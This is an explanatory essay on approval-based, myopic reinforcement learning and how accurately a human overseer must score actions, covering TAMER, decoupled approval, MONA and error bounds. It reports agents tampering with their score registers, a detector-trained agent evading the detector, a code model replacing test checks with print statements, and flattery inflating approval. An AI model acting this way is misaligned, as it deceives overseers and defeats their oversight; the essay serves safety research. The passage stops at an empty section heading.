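# Can a human overseer judge actions accurately enough? The accuracy assumption in approval-based training

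## What approval-based training asks of the human overseer

In approval-based training, a person or group called the overseer scores an AI agent's actions one at a time, and the agent learns to take whichever action it expects to score highest. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical scores. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent works out for itself which early actions lead to good results later. Under approval-based training the overseer has to work this out instead, because the score for an action should already cover its consequences, however far off they are. The agent looks no further than its next score, so it will behave as though it had planned ahead if the overseer judges consequences well, and will learn the overseer's mistakes if not.

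### Sending an email now or later

A software assistant in an office might need to answer a client who has written to ask for a price. It can reply at once with the price on file, which may be out of date, or check with the supplier first.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms for such a choice. The state is a complete description of the world at that moment, which here includes the client's message, the price on file, the true price and the client's patience. The actions are "send now" and "gather facts". The policy is the rule the assistant uses to pick an action in each state. It can be random, so the assistant might send now four times out of five. Each action brings a reward, a number that measures how good that one step was.

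Suppose that a quick reply earns 3, and that the muddle over a wrong price then costs 2 on average. Gathering facts costs 1, for the delay, and the accurate reply that follows earns 5. To compare the two courses one adds up the rewards and shrinks the later ones. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much they shrink: a reward one step away counts γ times its face value, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. The sum is the return:

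return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

| Action | Reward this step | Reward next step | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send now | 3 | −2 | 1.2 |
| Gather facts | −1 | 5 | 3.5 |

When the rewards express what the overseer really wants, this sum is the true return, and here it is higher for gathering facts. If γ were 0, only the present step would count, so the hasty email would score 3 and gathering facts would score −1.

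The two totals in the last column are Q-values. An action's Q-value is the expected return from taking it and then following a stated policy, so it depends on later behaviour. The 3.5 is correct only if the assistant, once it has the right price, does the best thing available and sends it. Q∗ denotes Q-values under the best possible later policy. A real policy may be much worse. An assistant early in its training might gather the facts, send the reply three times in ten, and otherwise let the matter drop for a reward of 0. Its Q-value for gathering facts would be −1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 5), or 0.35, and it would do better to send the unchecked price.

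The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. An assistant that sends now 80% of the time, gathers facts the other 20%, and always follows up properly averages 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.66. Gathering facts has an advantage of 1.84, and sending now −0.46.

### Rewarding a step and approving of it

The reward of −1 for gathering facts fairly reflects an hour's delay, but it is a bad guide to the decision. Approval scores the whole decision, including both the delay and the later benefit. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on teaching robots, similarly distinguishes evaluative feedback from the reward of standard reinforcement learning. Evaluative feedback accounts for each action's long-term consequences, based on the human teacher's prior knowledge of the task.

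Because the score already accounts for an action's future consequences, the agent should maximise only the current score. This is myopic optimisation. A designer can implement it by taking an off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm, using approval in place of reward, and setting the discount factor γ to 0.

Leaving γ at 0.9 would count future rewards twice and lead the agent to favor needless checks. Suppose the overseer's approval equals Q∗ exactly. Once the assistant has checked the price, sending the reply gets an approval of 5. Checking a second time loses another point to delay and brings no benefit, so it gets −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. The overseer has ranked the two actions correctly. But an agent that adds up discounted approvals collects 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.0 for checking once and then sending, and 3.5 + 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.81 × 5 = 10.7 for checking twice and then sending, because each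 extra check earns credit for the email again. The second check lowers the true return from 3.5 to 2.15. With γ = 0, the assistant compares 5 with 3.5 and sends the reply.

### From button presses to a formal assumption

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), an early version of the idea, was meant to let people with no programming skill teach an agent, not to make agents safe. The trainer watches the agent and signals "good" or "bad". The agent learns to predict the trainer's scores and takes the action with the highest predicted score. It ignores the return because the method assumes the trainer has already considered where each action leads. In Tetris, the agent learned to play decently within three games.

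Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, explained how a human trainer makes credit assignment easier. An agent that learns from ordinary reward has to work out which of its many past actions led to the reward. An attentive trainer removes most of this difficulty by judging each piece of behaviour within moments of seeing it. The trainer's score labels the behaviour directly, so it is not an exact substitute for a reward function. The agent doesn't need to predict the scores exactly, because it ends up with the same policy if its predictions rank the actions as the trainer does.

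Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014 for a different reason: he wanted an alternative to agents that pursue goals. His agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. A designer who gives a powerful agent a goal must get the goal right for every situation the agent might bring about, whereas an overseer who approves actions can deal with each situation as it arises. Christiano acknowledged that the overseer's judgment limits how well the agent can perform. An approval-directed chess player, for example, makes the moves that look good to its overseer, even though they are sometimes wrong.

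In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) turned the proposal into algorithms they could prove things about. They were concerned with tampering, where an agent raises its scores by interfering with the process that delivers them. For instance, an assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings might gradually shift the user's tastes towards things that are easier to satisfy. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, so an action that inflates the scores gets no special credit for doing so. This helps the overseer's honest score reach the learning algorithm intact, but the theory assumes that the score is correct.

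### What the assumption contains

Uesato and colleagues assume that the user "knows the environment well enough to give accurate approval". They count approval as accurate if an agent that maximises expected approval at each step also maximises the expected discounted true return. If δ(s, a) is the approval of action a in state s, then in every state, any action that maximises δ(s, a) must also maximise Q∗(s, a). The scale of the scores doesn't matter, so an overseer may give the two email options 3.5 and 1.2, or 8 and 2, as long as the better action gets the higher score.

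The MONA paper assumes that people can meet this condition and doesn't try to show it. It leaves the question of how to obtain accurate approval to future work, and its experiments replace the human with a program built to satisfy the condition. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from the still unsolved problem of how to construct approval, and in particular how far approval may depend on the outcomes an agent achieves.

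Knowing the environment "well enough" to judge even the email decision takes four kinds of knowledge, and an overseer who lacks one of them can rank the options wrongly.

The overseer has to predict how the world will respond, including whether the client will notice a wrong price and how much a checked price will please them. Small misjudgements can combine to reverse the overseer's ranking. An overseer who believes that nobody will notice the wrong price values sending now at 3 instead of 1.2, but still correctly prefers gathering facts, at 3.5. If the same overseer also values the accurate reply at 4 instead of 5, the value of gathering facts drops to 2.6, and sending now ranks higher. Uesato and colleagues point out that decoupling makes the prediction harder, because the overseer often scores an action that the agent never took and so has to imagine its effects.

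The value of an action also depends on what the agent does afterwards. Gathering facts is worth 3.5 if the assistant will use them and 0.35 if it will mostly forget to. The simulated approver in the DeepMind experiments gave scores close to Q∗, as though the agent would act perfectly from the next step on. Uesato and colleagues concede that approval should ideally track the Q-value under the agent's current policy, but the overseer would then have to revise the scores as the agent learns, and they suspect that people would find this an unnatural way to supervise. The two standards coincide once the agent behaves optimally. Until then, approval based on Q∗ will lead a forgetful assistant to collect facts it does not use. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) models human feedback as an advantage, with the learner's current policy as the baseline. More simply, an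 overseer could judge whether an action would help them if they had to finish the job themselves. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepMind proposal that combines myopic optimisation with approval, rates this among the safest options and also the most restrictive, since the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan.

The formal definition makes approval a function of the state, which is a complete description of the situation. People have only a partial view, which OpenAI calls an observation. Suppose the assistant has already confirmed the price in a window that the overseer cannot see. Sending is now the right move (5), so an overseer who approves of more checking (3.5) makes a mistake, even with a faultless understanding of clients and suppliers.

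The remaining requirement, which is easy to overlook, is that overseers know what they want. The −1 for delay is a judgement about how much an hour matters, not a fact about the office. If it were −4, gathering facts would be worth only 0.5, and sending the hasty email would be the better choice. An overseer who hasn't decided how much speed to give up for accuracy, or whose answer changes from day to day, cannot give scores that follow any one true return. Knox and Stone warned that human scores change over time, since trainers tend to expect more as the agent improves.

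### Why designers accept the burden

Ordinary reinforcement learning requires much less of the overseer, because it is much easier to recognise that a client is satisfied than to predict it. The overseer can give the email a 0, wait for the client's answer, and score that. The algorithm then attributes that score to the decision that led to it.

Knox and Stone moved the work to the trainer largely because it made learning faster. For more capable agents, the main argument is safety. An ordinary agent tends to keep any sequence of actions that ends in high reward, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In Go, a baffling strategy that wins is welcome because the rules define winning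 exactly. When the reward only approximates what people want, an overseer cannot always tell whether a baffling strategy with a high score is a discovery or reward hacking, which means earning a high score by behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it.

Myopic optimisation of approval removes the agent's incentive to look for such strategies. For example, an odd turn of phrase in today's email, followed by three particular messages next week, might lead the client to click the top satisfaction rating whatever the service had been like. Ordinary training would reinforce the odd phrase because it credits earlier actions with later rewards. Under approval-based training, the reward for the phrase depends only on what the overseer thinks of it today, so if the overseer sees no point in it, the agent gains nothing by using it. In *MONA*, a blog post on the same method, Farquhar,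 Lindner and Shah call the usual source of an agent's long-term planning "foresight-via-optimization" and the alternative "foresight-via-reward". When all the foresight comes through the overseer's score, training gives the agent an incentive only for strategies that make sense to the overseer. The overseer only has to withhold approval from steps whose merit they cannot see, even if they never detect the trick with the satisfaction ratings.

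This protection is incomplete. The agent still gains by making a single action look better than it is, and removing an incentive does not guarantee that the trained agent will never form a long plan of its own. The method also loses plans like AlphaGo's 37th move, which are excellent for reasons no overseer could have given beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues think this loss is worth accepting for strongly superhuman systems, but in 2025 they advised against using the method on the systems that existed then.

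The overseer also has to judge each action before its outcome is known, which means predicting how it will turn out. This is called foresight feedback, and the protection against opaque plans depends on it. If the client's top rating can later raise the approval for last week's odd phrase, the system is rewarded for outcomes, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and regains the incentive to make opaque plans.

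## How accurate approval has to be

An overseer who scores actions before seeing how they turn out will get many of the scores wrong, but plenty of these errors are harmless. A myopic agent uses the scores only to choose among the actions open to it now, so an error does harm only if it gives a worse action the highest score.

### Only the order matters

The scale of the overseer's scores doesn't matter, and it can change from state to state. The overseer can add 10 to every score in one state and nothing in another, or stretch one end of the scale and squeeze the other, and the best action stays the same. In symbols, if f is any strictly increasing function, the action that maximises f(Q∗(s, a)) also maximises Q∗(s, a). Uesato and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on "value advice", in which the person had to estimate the total discounted reward as a number. As long as the best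 action is ranked first, the order of the others also makes no difference to an agent that has finished learning.

Ordinary rewards have to be more accurate. Adding the same constant c to every reward doesn't change which actions are best, because it raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ), as a University of Washington course exercise has students prove. But adding a constant that differs between states can change which actions are best. Suppose the overseer feels sorry for the assistant whenever a client is angry, and adds 10 to the score of whatever it does next. With γ at 0.9, an ordinary agent gains 9 points by provoking a client, because the extra 10 arrives one step later. A myopic agent gains nothing by doing so, because the overseer scores the provocation on its merits, and once the client is angry, every option gets the same extra 10 points.

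Changes of scale matter when several raters score the same action, because the agent then maximises their average score. If two raters give action A scores of 5 and 5, and action B scores of 9 and 2, B wins with an average of 5.5 to A's 5. If both raters instead report the square roots of their scores, each still ranks the actions in the same order, but A wins with an average of 2.24 to B's 2.21. Raters whose scores are averaged therefore need to share a scale, or at least use scales that differ only by a constant.

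A correct ranking also determines only where training should end up, not how long it takes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this for language models, where a separate scoring model often stands in for the human and each complete answer counts as one action. Most of this training uses policy gradients, which shift probability towards answers that score above average. If the answers a model tends to give all get nearly the same score, the shift is tiny. Razin and colleagues proved that training time grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using a scoring model that ranked every pair of answers correctly by construction, but whose scores they had squeezed together without changing their order. The language model improved more slowly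 than it did under less accurate scoring models, none of which ranked more than 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly, although with enough training, inaccurate scores can make the true quality stall or fall. An overseer should therefore spread the scores out, particularly among the actions the agent is already likely to take.

### What correct scores would achieve

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about MONA agents that receive the right scores. They split each score into the environment's reward for the step and the overseer's estimate of the value of what follows. For gathering facts, the reward is −1 and the future value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the score is 3.5.

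Theorem C.3 assumes an ideal overseer, whose estimate equals the expected value of what comes next under the best possible policy. The two parts of the score then add up to Q∗, and the agent picks the action with the highest Q∗ in every state. By Bellman's optimality condition, such a policy is optimal. Farquhar and colleagues call the theorem an "existence proof". It shows that a myopic agent can find the best policy for any task if somebody can supply such scores.

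Theorem C.4 requires less of the overseer, who may be far from perfect at the task. The overseer scores each action by how well things would go if they took over from the next step and worked in their usual way. The resulting agent does at least as well as the overseer from every state. Suppose the agent makes one choice and then hands over. It picks the action with the highest value given that the overseer will finish the job, so the result is at least as good as if the overseer had made that choice too. The same reasoning applies if the agent makes two choices before handing over, or any larger number, so it also applies if the agent never hands over.

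Suppose an overseer always gathers facts but follows up only three times in ten, and knows it. Their own return is 0.35. They score gathering facts at 0.35, based on how often they themselves forget to follow up, and sending now at 1.2. The assistant therefore sends now and earns 1.2, which is more than the overseer earns but less than the 3.5 it could have earned by gathering facts. Once it had the right price, it would have followed up every time, because the overseer rates sending the reply at 5 and dropping the matter at 0.

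Both theorems assume exact values and an agent that maximises them perfectly.

### From errors in scores to lost return

To see what happens when the scores are only roughly right, let ε be the largest error in any of them, so that δ(s, a) is within ε of Q∗(s, a) for every action in every state. Call the best action a∗ and the agent's choice b. The agent chose b because its score was at least as high as that of a∗. At worst the overseer has overrated b by ε and underrated a∗ by ε, which gives

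Q∗(s, b) ≥ δ(s, b) − ε ≥ δ(s, a∗) − ε ≥ Q∗(s, a∗) − 2ε

One choice therefore costs at most 2ε, provided that everything afterwards goes perfectly. It may not, because the agent relies on the same flawed scores at the next step. Let L be the largest loss, from any starting state, that comes from following the agent's policy instead of the best one. The loss from a state has two parts: the cost of the choice made there, which is at most 2ε, and the loss from the next state onwards, which is at most L and counts γ times as much. So

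L ≤ 2ε + γL, and therefore L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

The same figure comes from adding up 2ε + γ2ε + γ²2ε and so on.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved this for agents that act on learned estimates of Q∗, and the algebra is the same when the estimates come from a person. They credit an earlier, slightly looser version to a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas. A similar guarantee holds for overseers who score by their own way of working, as in Theorem C.4. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give it in general form: if the estimated value of each state under some existing policy is off by at most ε, an agent that acts on the estimates can do worse than that policy by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). An overseer who slightly misjudges their own abilities may therefore train an agent slightly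 worse than they are.

The loss is often zero. If the gap between the best action and the runner-up exceeds 2ε in every state, errors of at most ε per score can't reverse their order, and the agent behaves optimally. The gap in the email example is 2.3, so errors below 1.15 in each score are harmless. The overseer who overrated sending now by 1.8 still chose correctly. They chose wrongly only when they also underrated gathering facts by 0.9, because the two errors then totaled 2.7, which is more than the gap.

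Where the gap in value between the best action and the runner-up is small, errors easily reverse their order, but choosing the runner-up loses little value. Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used this to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still poor. He tested it on a simple task in which an agent moves along a chain of 500 states, with a discount factor of 0.95. When the error in the agent's estimates fell tenfold, the lost return fell roughly seventyfold. He also proved that, for tasks with two actions, the loss shrinks faster than the error whenever small gaps are rare enough.

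### Why long horizons make it harder

When every reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. If every score is within 0.05 of the truth, the loss is at most 2 × 0.05/0.01 = 10, a tenth of the maximum return. If scores can be off by 5, which is 5% of the maximum return, the bound rises to 1,000 and guarantees nothing, because no agent can lose more than 100.

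| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Bound if scores are within 0.05 | Bound if scores are within 5% of the highest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

The bound falls below the highest possible return only when ε is less than 0.5, so the overseer has to value each action to within half of the maximum reward for a single step, however long the horizon. As a percentage of the maximum return, the allowed error shrinks as the horizon grows, from 5% at γ = 0.9 to 0.5% at γ = 0.99 and 0.05% at γ = 0.999.

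A simple case reaches the bound exactly. Suppose an agent faces the same choice forever, between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.9, with γ at 0.99. Always taking the better action returns 100. Taking the worse action once and the better one from then on returns 99.9. An overseer who scores both at 99.95 is wrong by only 0.05 each time, or about one part in two thousand. But if the agent always breaks the tie the wrong way, it gets 90. Each mistake loses little reward, as Farahmand's argument implies, but the losses add up because the agent makes the same mistake at every step.

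This is still a worst case, because it requires full-sized errors in the harmful direction at every decision the agent reaches. Many errors about the distant future instead shift the ratings of all the available actions by a similar amount. An overseer who is 5 points too optimistic about the client relationship will probably overrate both email options by 5 points, and a constant shared by every action in a state does no harm. The error ε is only what remains after subtracting that constant, so it may be far smaller than the error in the overseer's forecast.

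Kakade and Langford also prove an exact formula, the performance difference lemma, for the gap in performance between two policies. Here, it implies that the agent's total loss is the discounted sum of the losses from its choices in the states it reaches. If the agent loses 0.1 on every step at γ = 0.99, the total is 10. If it loses 0.1 on only one step in twenty, spread evenly over time, the total is 0.5. Errors about situations that never arise add nothing. Being right on average is much easier than being right everywhere, but Kakade and Langford's guarantee for it depends on changing the policy a little at a time. An agent that switches all at once to whatever scores best may reach states where the scores are inaccurate. How much smaller losses are in practice than in the worst case has to be measured, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* lists a systematic test of approval quality at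 different optimisation horizons as future work.

Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in return can also hide a complete failure. Suppose the only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the start, reaching the goal is worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so an agent that never gets there loses only that much. A designer who reads the bound as a measure of success therefore has to choose the rewards and the discount factor carefully.

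### Judging too short a stretch of the future

Overseers who give too little weight to the future consistently favor earlier rewards. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 10 points after three steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the agent should wait. An overseer who in effect uses a discount factor of 0.45 values waiting at only 0.45³ × 10 = 0.91 and approves of taking the point now, a mistake that nothing else in the agent's training will correct.

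The overseer can judge this choice correctly without knowing the true discount factor, γ = 0.9, because waiting ranks first under any effective discount factor above 0.464. Longer delays require a more accurate discount factor. At the true γ, it is worth waiting up to 21 steps for the 10 points. An overseer who discounts at 0.8 judges correctly for delays of up to 10 steps, then approves the wrong action for every delay from 11 to 21. One who discounts at 0.45 approves the wrong action for every delay from 3 to 21 steps. A mildly short-sighted overseer can therefore do well on short tasks, so success on them is weak evidence about long ones.

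### Noise and bias

Some errors vary from one score to the next, because a rater is tired, for example, or reads one draft more carefully than another. Suppose the true gap between two actions is 1 and each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √2, and a single rater puts the wrong action first 24% of the time. Averaging the scores of nine raters divides the noise by three and cuts that error rate to 1.7%.

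The agent can do some of this averaging itself because it learns the expected approval of an action. Scoring the same action repeatedly therefore has the same effect as asking more raters, as long as the errors are independent. But the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of scores, so a gap of 0.1 needs 900 raters instead of nine for the same 1.7%. Long tasks contain many choices with gaps like that, such as whether to spend one more minute checking. Still, a designer can overcome independent noise by collecting enough scores. Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in a small simulated task and found that good behaviour was possible without perfect foresight.

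Averaging does not reduce a bias that the raters share. If they all overrate the worse action by 1.5, perhaps because it is written more confidently, a true gap of 1 in favour of the better action becomes an apparent gap of 0.5 in favour of the worse one. One rater then picks the wrong action 64% of the time, nine raters together pick it 86% of the time, and a hundred almost always pick it. Agreement among raters who share a bias is not evidence of accuracy, because adding more of them makes the group more likely to choose the wrong action.

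Noise can also turn into something like bias. If a rater scores an action once and the designer trains a model on that score, any error in the score stays in the model. The agent then gets the same error every time it queries the model.

### Why training finds the overrated actions

An agent in training tries many actions and keeps those that score well, which favours both good actions and actions the overseer has overrated. The decision analysts Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse. In their example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, someone estimates the value of three equally good options, with independent errors that average zero. Although each option's estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate looks, on average, 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. With 100 equally good options, the figure is about 2.5.

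The effect grows slowly with the number of actions. For N options with normally distributed errors, the average overestimate stays below √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which is 3.0 for a hundred options and 5.3 for a million. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on picking the best of many model outputs, uses this limit, and *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that it holds whatever the options' true values are. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) confirmed this while replacing some faulty simulation results from their original paper.

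*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a model that separates the real gain from selection from the apparent gain due to measurement error. Each candidate action's score is its true value plus an error shared by all the candidates and an error specific to that candidate. The shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins. If the candidates' true values vary as much as their individual errors do, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average is real. The top scorer of 100 is then about 1.8 standard deviations better than the average action, so picking it was the right decision, even though its score overstates its lead by about another 1.8.

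Selection does worse when most of the candidates are harmful. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a set of test questions. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of the proposals, depending on the setting, were real improvements. When the models used the same 16 questions for every choice, they ended up scoring 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These scores came from test questions rather than human approval, but the step of keeping whatever looks best is the same. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a change did no better than keeping the best scorer. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about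 6 points. For an overseer, the equivalent would be a second opinion from someone whose scores were not used in training, which would show how good the agent's preferred actions are but would not improve them.

The discussion so far assumes that every action is equally hard to judge. But an overseer judges familiar actions well and obscure ones badly, and this difference in accuracy matters more than the number of actions. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses what happens when the highest-scoring option is selected and the size of the scoring error depends on the option's true quality. As the number of options grows without limit, the true quality of the selected option approaches whatever level has the largest errors, even if that level is worse than a random pick. Suppose an agent can try 50 ordinary actions worth 0 and 50 obscure actions worth −1, and the overseer's scoring errors have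 a standard deviation of 1 for the ordinary actions and 3 for the obscure ones. The highest score is about 2.2 on average among the ordinary actions and about 5.7 among the obscure ones. The agent therefore almost always chooses an obscure action, even though every obscure action is worse than every ordinary one.

An overseer's accuracy on typical actions is therefore a poor guide to how the trained agent will behave. The overseer can score a random sample accurately and still misjudge the few actions that the agent comes to prefer. If the errors are fresh each time, further scoring will expose an overrated action, because the agent keeps taking it. Further scoring won't expose shared biases or errors fixed in a trained model. The overseer can compensate by marking down whatever they cannot follow. Taking 5 points off every obscure action in the example would usually put an ordinary one on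 top, but it would lower the good obscure actions too. To do this, the overseer has to know which actions they are bad at judging.

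## Decoupled approval: an experiment with a simulated, well-informed approver

Even an overseer who ranks every action correctly cannot train a good agent if the agent can change the scores before the learning algorithm receives them. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) distinguishes two assumptions that designers usually make together. Feedback is secure if it reaches the agent as the overseer gave it, and accurate if it reflects what the overseer wants. Both *REALab* and the decoupled approval experiments, which largely the same DeepMind team ran on the REALab platform, assume that feedback is accurate but not that it is secure.

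*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a recent example of insecure feedback. The researchers use reinforcement learning to train a language model to program, and deliberately let it write to the files that test its code. The model learns to replace the checks in the test function with print statements, so the tests always pass and it earns high scores whether or not its programs work. A designer can prevent this by locking the files. An overseer's opinions are harder to protect because an assistant can influence them whenever it talks to the overseer.

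### Why an equal distortion cancels

Suppose an assistant can either answer a client, which deserves an approval of 1, or edit the log that holds its scores, which deserves 0. Editing adds 10 to the score the log records on that step. If the assistant always requests approval for the action it has just taken, it receives a score of 1 for answering and 10 for editing. Myopic optimisation doesn't remove the incentive to edit, because the inflated score arrives within the same step.

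The overseer could instead score each action before the assistant carries it out, but Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical because the assistant would have to wait for a human at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait, because the action the assistant asks about is independent of the one it carries out. If it chooses each option half the time, it edits the log on half of all steps, whichever action it is asking about. The recorded scores then average 1 + 5 = 6 for answering and 0 + 5 = 5 for editing. Both averages are 5 too high, so the difference between them is still the true gap of 1.

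The same cancellation occurs in DA-PG, which applies decoupled approval to policy gradients. Let k be the action the agent asks about, c the distortion, and π(k|s) the probability that the policy picks k in state s. After each answer, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)

where ∇log π(k|s) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. The distortion depends on the action the agent carried out, which is independent of k, so the average update splits into two parts:

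E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The last factor is zero:

E[∇log π(k|s)] = Σ π(k|s) × ∇π(k|s)/π(k|s) = ∇Σ π(k|s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change can make every action more likely, and giving them all the same bonus has no effect on average. The first part is the update that undistorted approval would have produced.

DA-QL, the other algorithm, estimates the approval of each action and usually picks the highest. Drawing the two actions independently isn't enough, because the policy changes during training. When it favours editing, the assistant edits more and asks about editing more, so questions about editing coincide with inflated scores more often than they should. DA-QL corrects for this by giving more weight to answers about actions the assistant rarely asks about. Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on a two-action task with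 the same numbers as the log example. DA-QL favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, but in only 15 without the correction. DA-PG did so in 95 runs, and the ordinary approval algorithms, in which the assistant asks about the action it takes, did so in none.

All of this requires the distortion to be the same whichever action the agent asks about, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. Suppose that flattering the overseer deserves a score of 0 and helping deserves 1, but an overseer who has just been flattered gives flattery 2 and helping still 1. Under decoupled approval, flattery then scores 2p on average, where p is the probability that the agent flatters. Training pushes the agent towards helping if p is below a half and towards flattery if p is above it. This fits with what Uesato and colleagues suspect, that decoupling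 may still work while such actions are rare. But if the effect of flattery lasts for many steps, even rare flattery can distort many scores.

### Apples and movable blocks

REALab makes the feedback channel a physical object in a simulated 3D world. A pair of blocks, called a register, stores each score as the distance between them, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block changes the next score the agent reads, while moving the other changes every later score until the episode ends.

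In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each in a large room. Standing on a sensor opens the door to a second room, where a large apple is worth 10 points and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the score supplied.

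| Agent | Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | True rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval QL | Approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL | Approval of a separate action | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval PG | Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Non-embedded | True rewards, through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

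The standard agent learned to move the blocks and ignore the apples. The ordinary approval agents collected apples until their route took them near a register, then threw or carried a block and returned to the task. They had no incentive to seek out the blocks because they optimized only the current score. DA-PG disturbed the blocks no more often than the agent with secure rewards, which gained nothing by moving them and presumably did so by accident.

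Each result averages only two training runs. Returns differed between runs by less than 1 point, and tampering rates by less than 3 percentage points, except for standard RL. The fall in tampering from 18% to 6% therefore looks real, but the gain in return from 13.4 to 13.7 could easily be chance. Most of the improvement over standard RL came with the switch to myopic optimisation of good approval scores, before decoupling was added. Decoupling made more difference to the Q-learning agents' return, which rose from 9.5 to 11.9.

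The tampering rates also depend on where the experimenters put the blocks. Kumar and colleagues report that they had to tune this in several experiments, because agents never discovered tampering when the blocks were too far from the apples. An agent can solve these tasks without knowing that the blocks exist, whereas a personal assistant can hardly do its job without dealing with its user. The blocks also allow only crude distortions. An agent can shift all its later scores by a constant, but it can't permanently raise the score for one action, as a persuasive assistant might.

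The same experiment tested a tampering detector, a neural network that penalised the standard agent when it appeared to tamper. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a separate agent that had already finished training. But an agent trained against the detector ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, mostly by spinning between the two blocks and nudging each a little at a time. The detector was accurate on the behaviour it had been shown, but training led the agent to behaviour that the detector scored wrongly, and an approver could fail in the same way.

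### An approver that already knew the task

No person scored any actions in these experiments. The approver was the Q-network of the non-embedded agent, which had learned the same task with direct access to the true rewards. When an agent asked about action k, the approval was

δ(s, k) = Q(s, k) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions a

Subtracting the average leaves the order of the actions unchanged. Uesato and colleagues describe this as a synthetic signal that satisfies their accuracy assumption. It does so only approximately, because a trained network's Q-values contain errors, but an agent acting on those values scored 14.8, the highest return in the experiment. DA-PG reached 93% of that return.

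The experiment therefore shows that, with decoupling, good judgement can reach the agent through a channel the agent can interfere with. It provides no evidence that a person could supply that judgement. It also provides little evidence about how much inaccuracy the method tolerates, because the main experiments did not vary the approver's quality.

On a second task, Seek-Avoid, what the approver approved of seemed to matter more than decoupling did. An approver trained only on the true rewards often disturbed the registers, and so did the agents trained on its scores. When Uesato and colleagues trained an approver with a penalty for tampering, every agent that learned from its approval tampered in only 1 to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling.

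Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who later worked on MONA, argued in the Alignment Newsletter that the method requires fairly little of an overseer in dealing with tampering. If an assistant proposes to rewrite the file that stores its ratings, the overseer only has to see that this wouldn't help with the job, not that it would also corrupt the ratings. That seems right when the action's only benefit is an inflated score. Seek-Avoid suggests that the argument is less reassuring when tampering is a side effect of useful work, since an overseer who doesn't notice the side effect will approve of the work anyway.

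Shah also pointed out that REALab puts the blocks back at the end of each episode. Decoupling stops training from reinforcing a tampering action, but the agent may still try one while exploring. If a single attempt does permanent damage, such as rewriting the program that computes its reward, learning not to repeat it comes too late.

### What a person would have to supply

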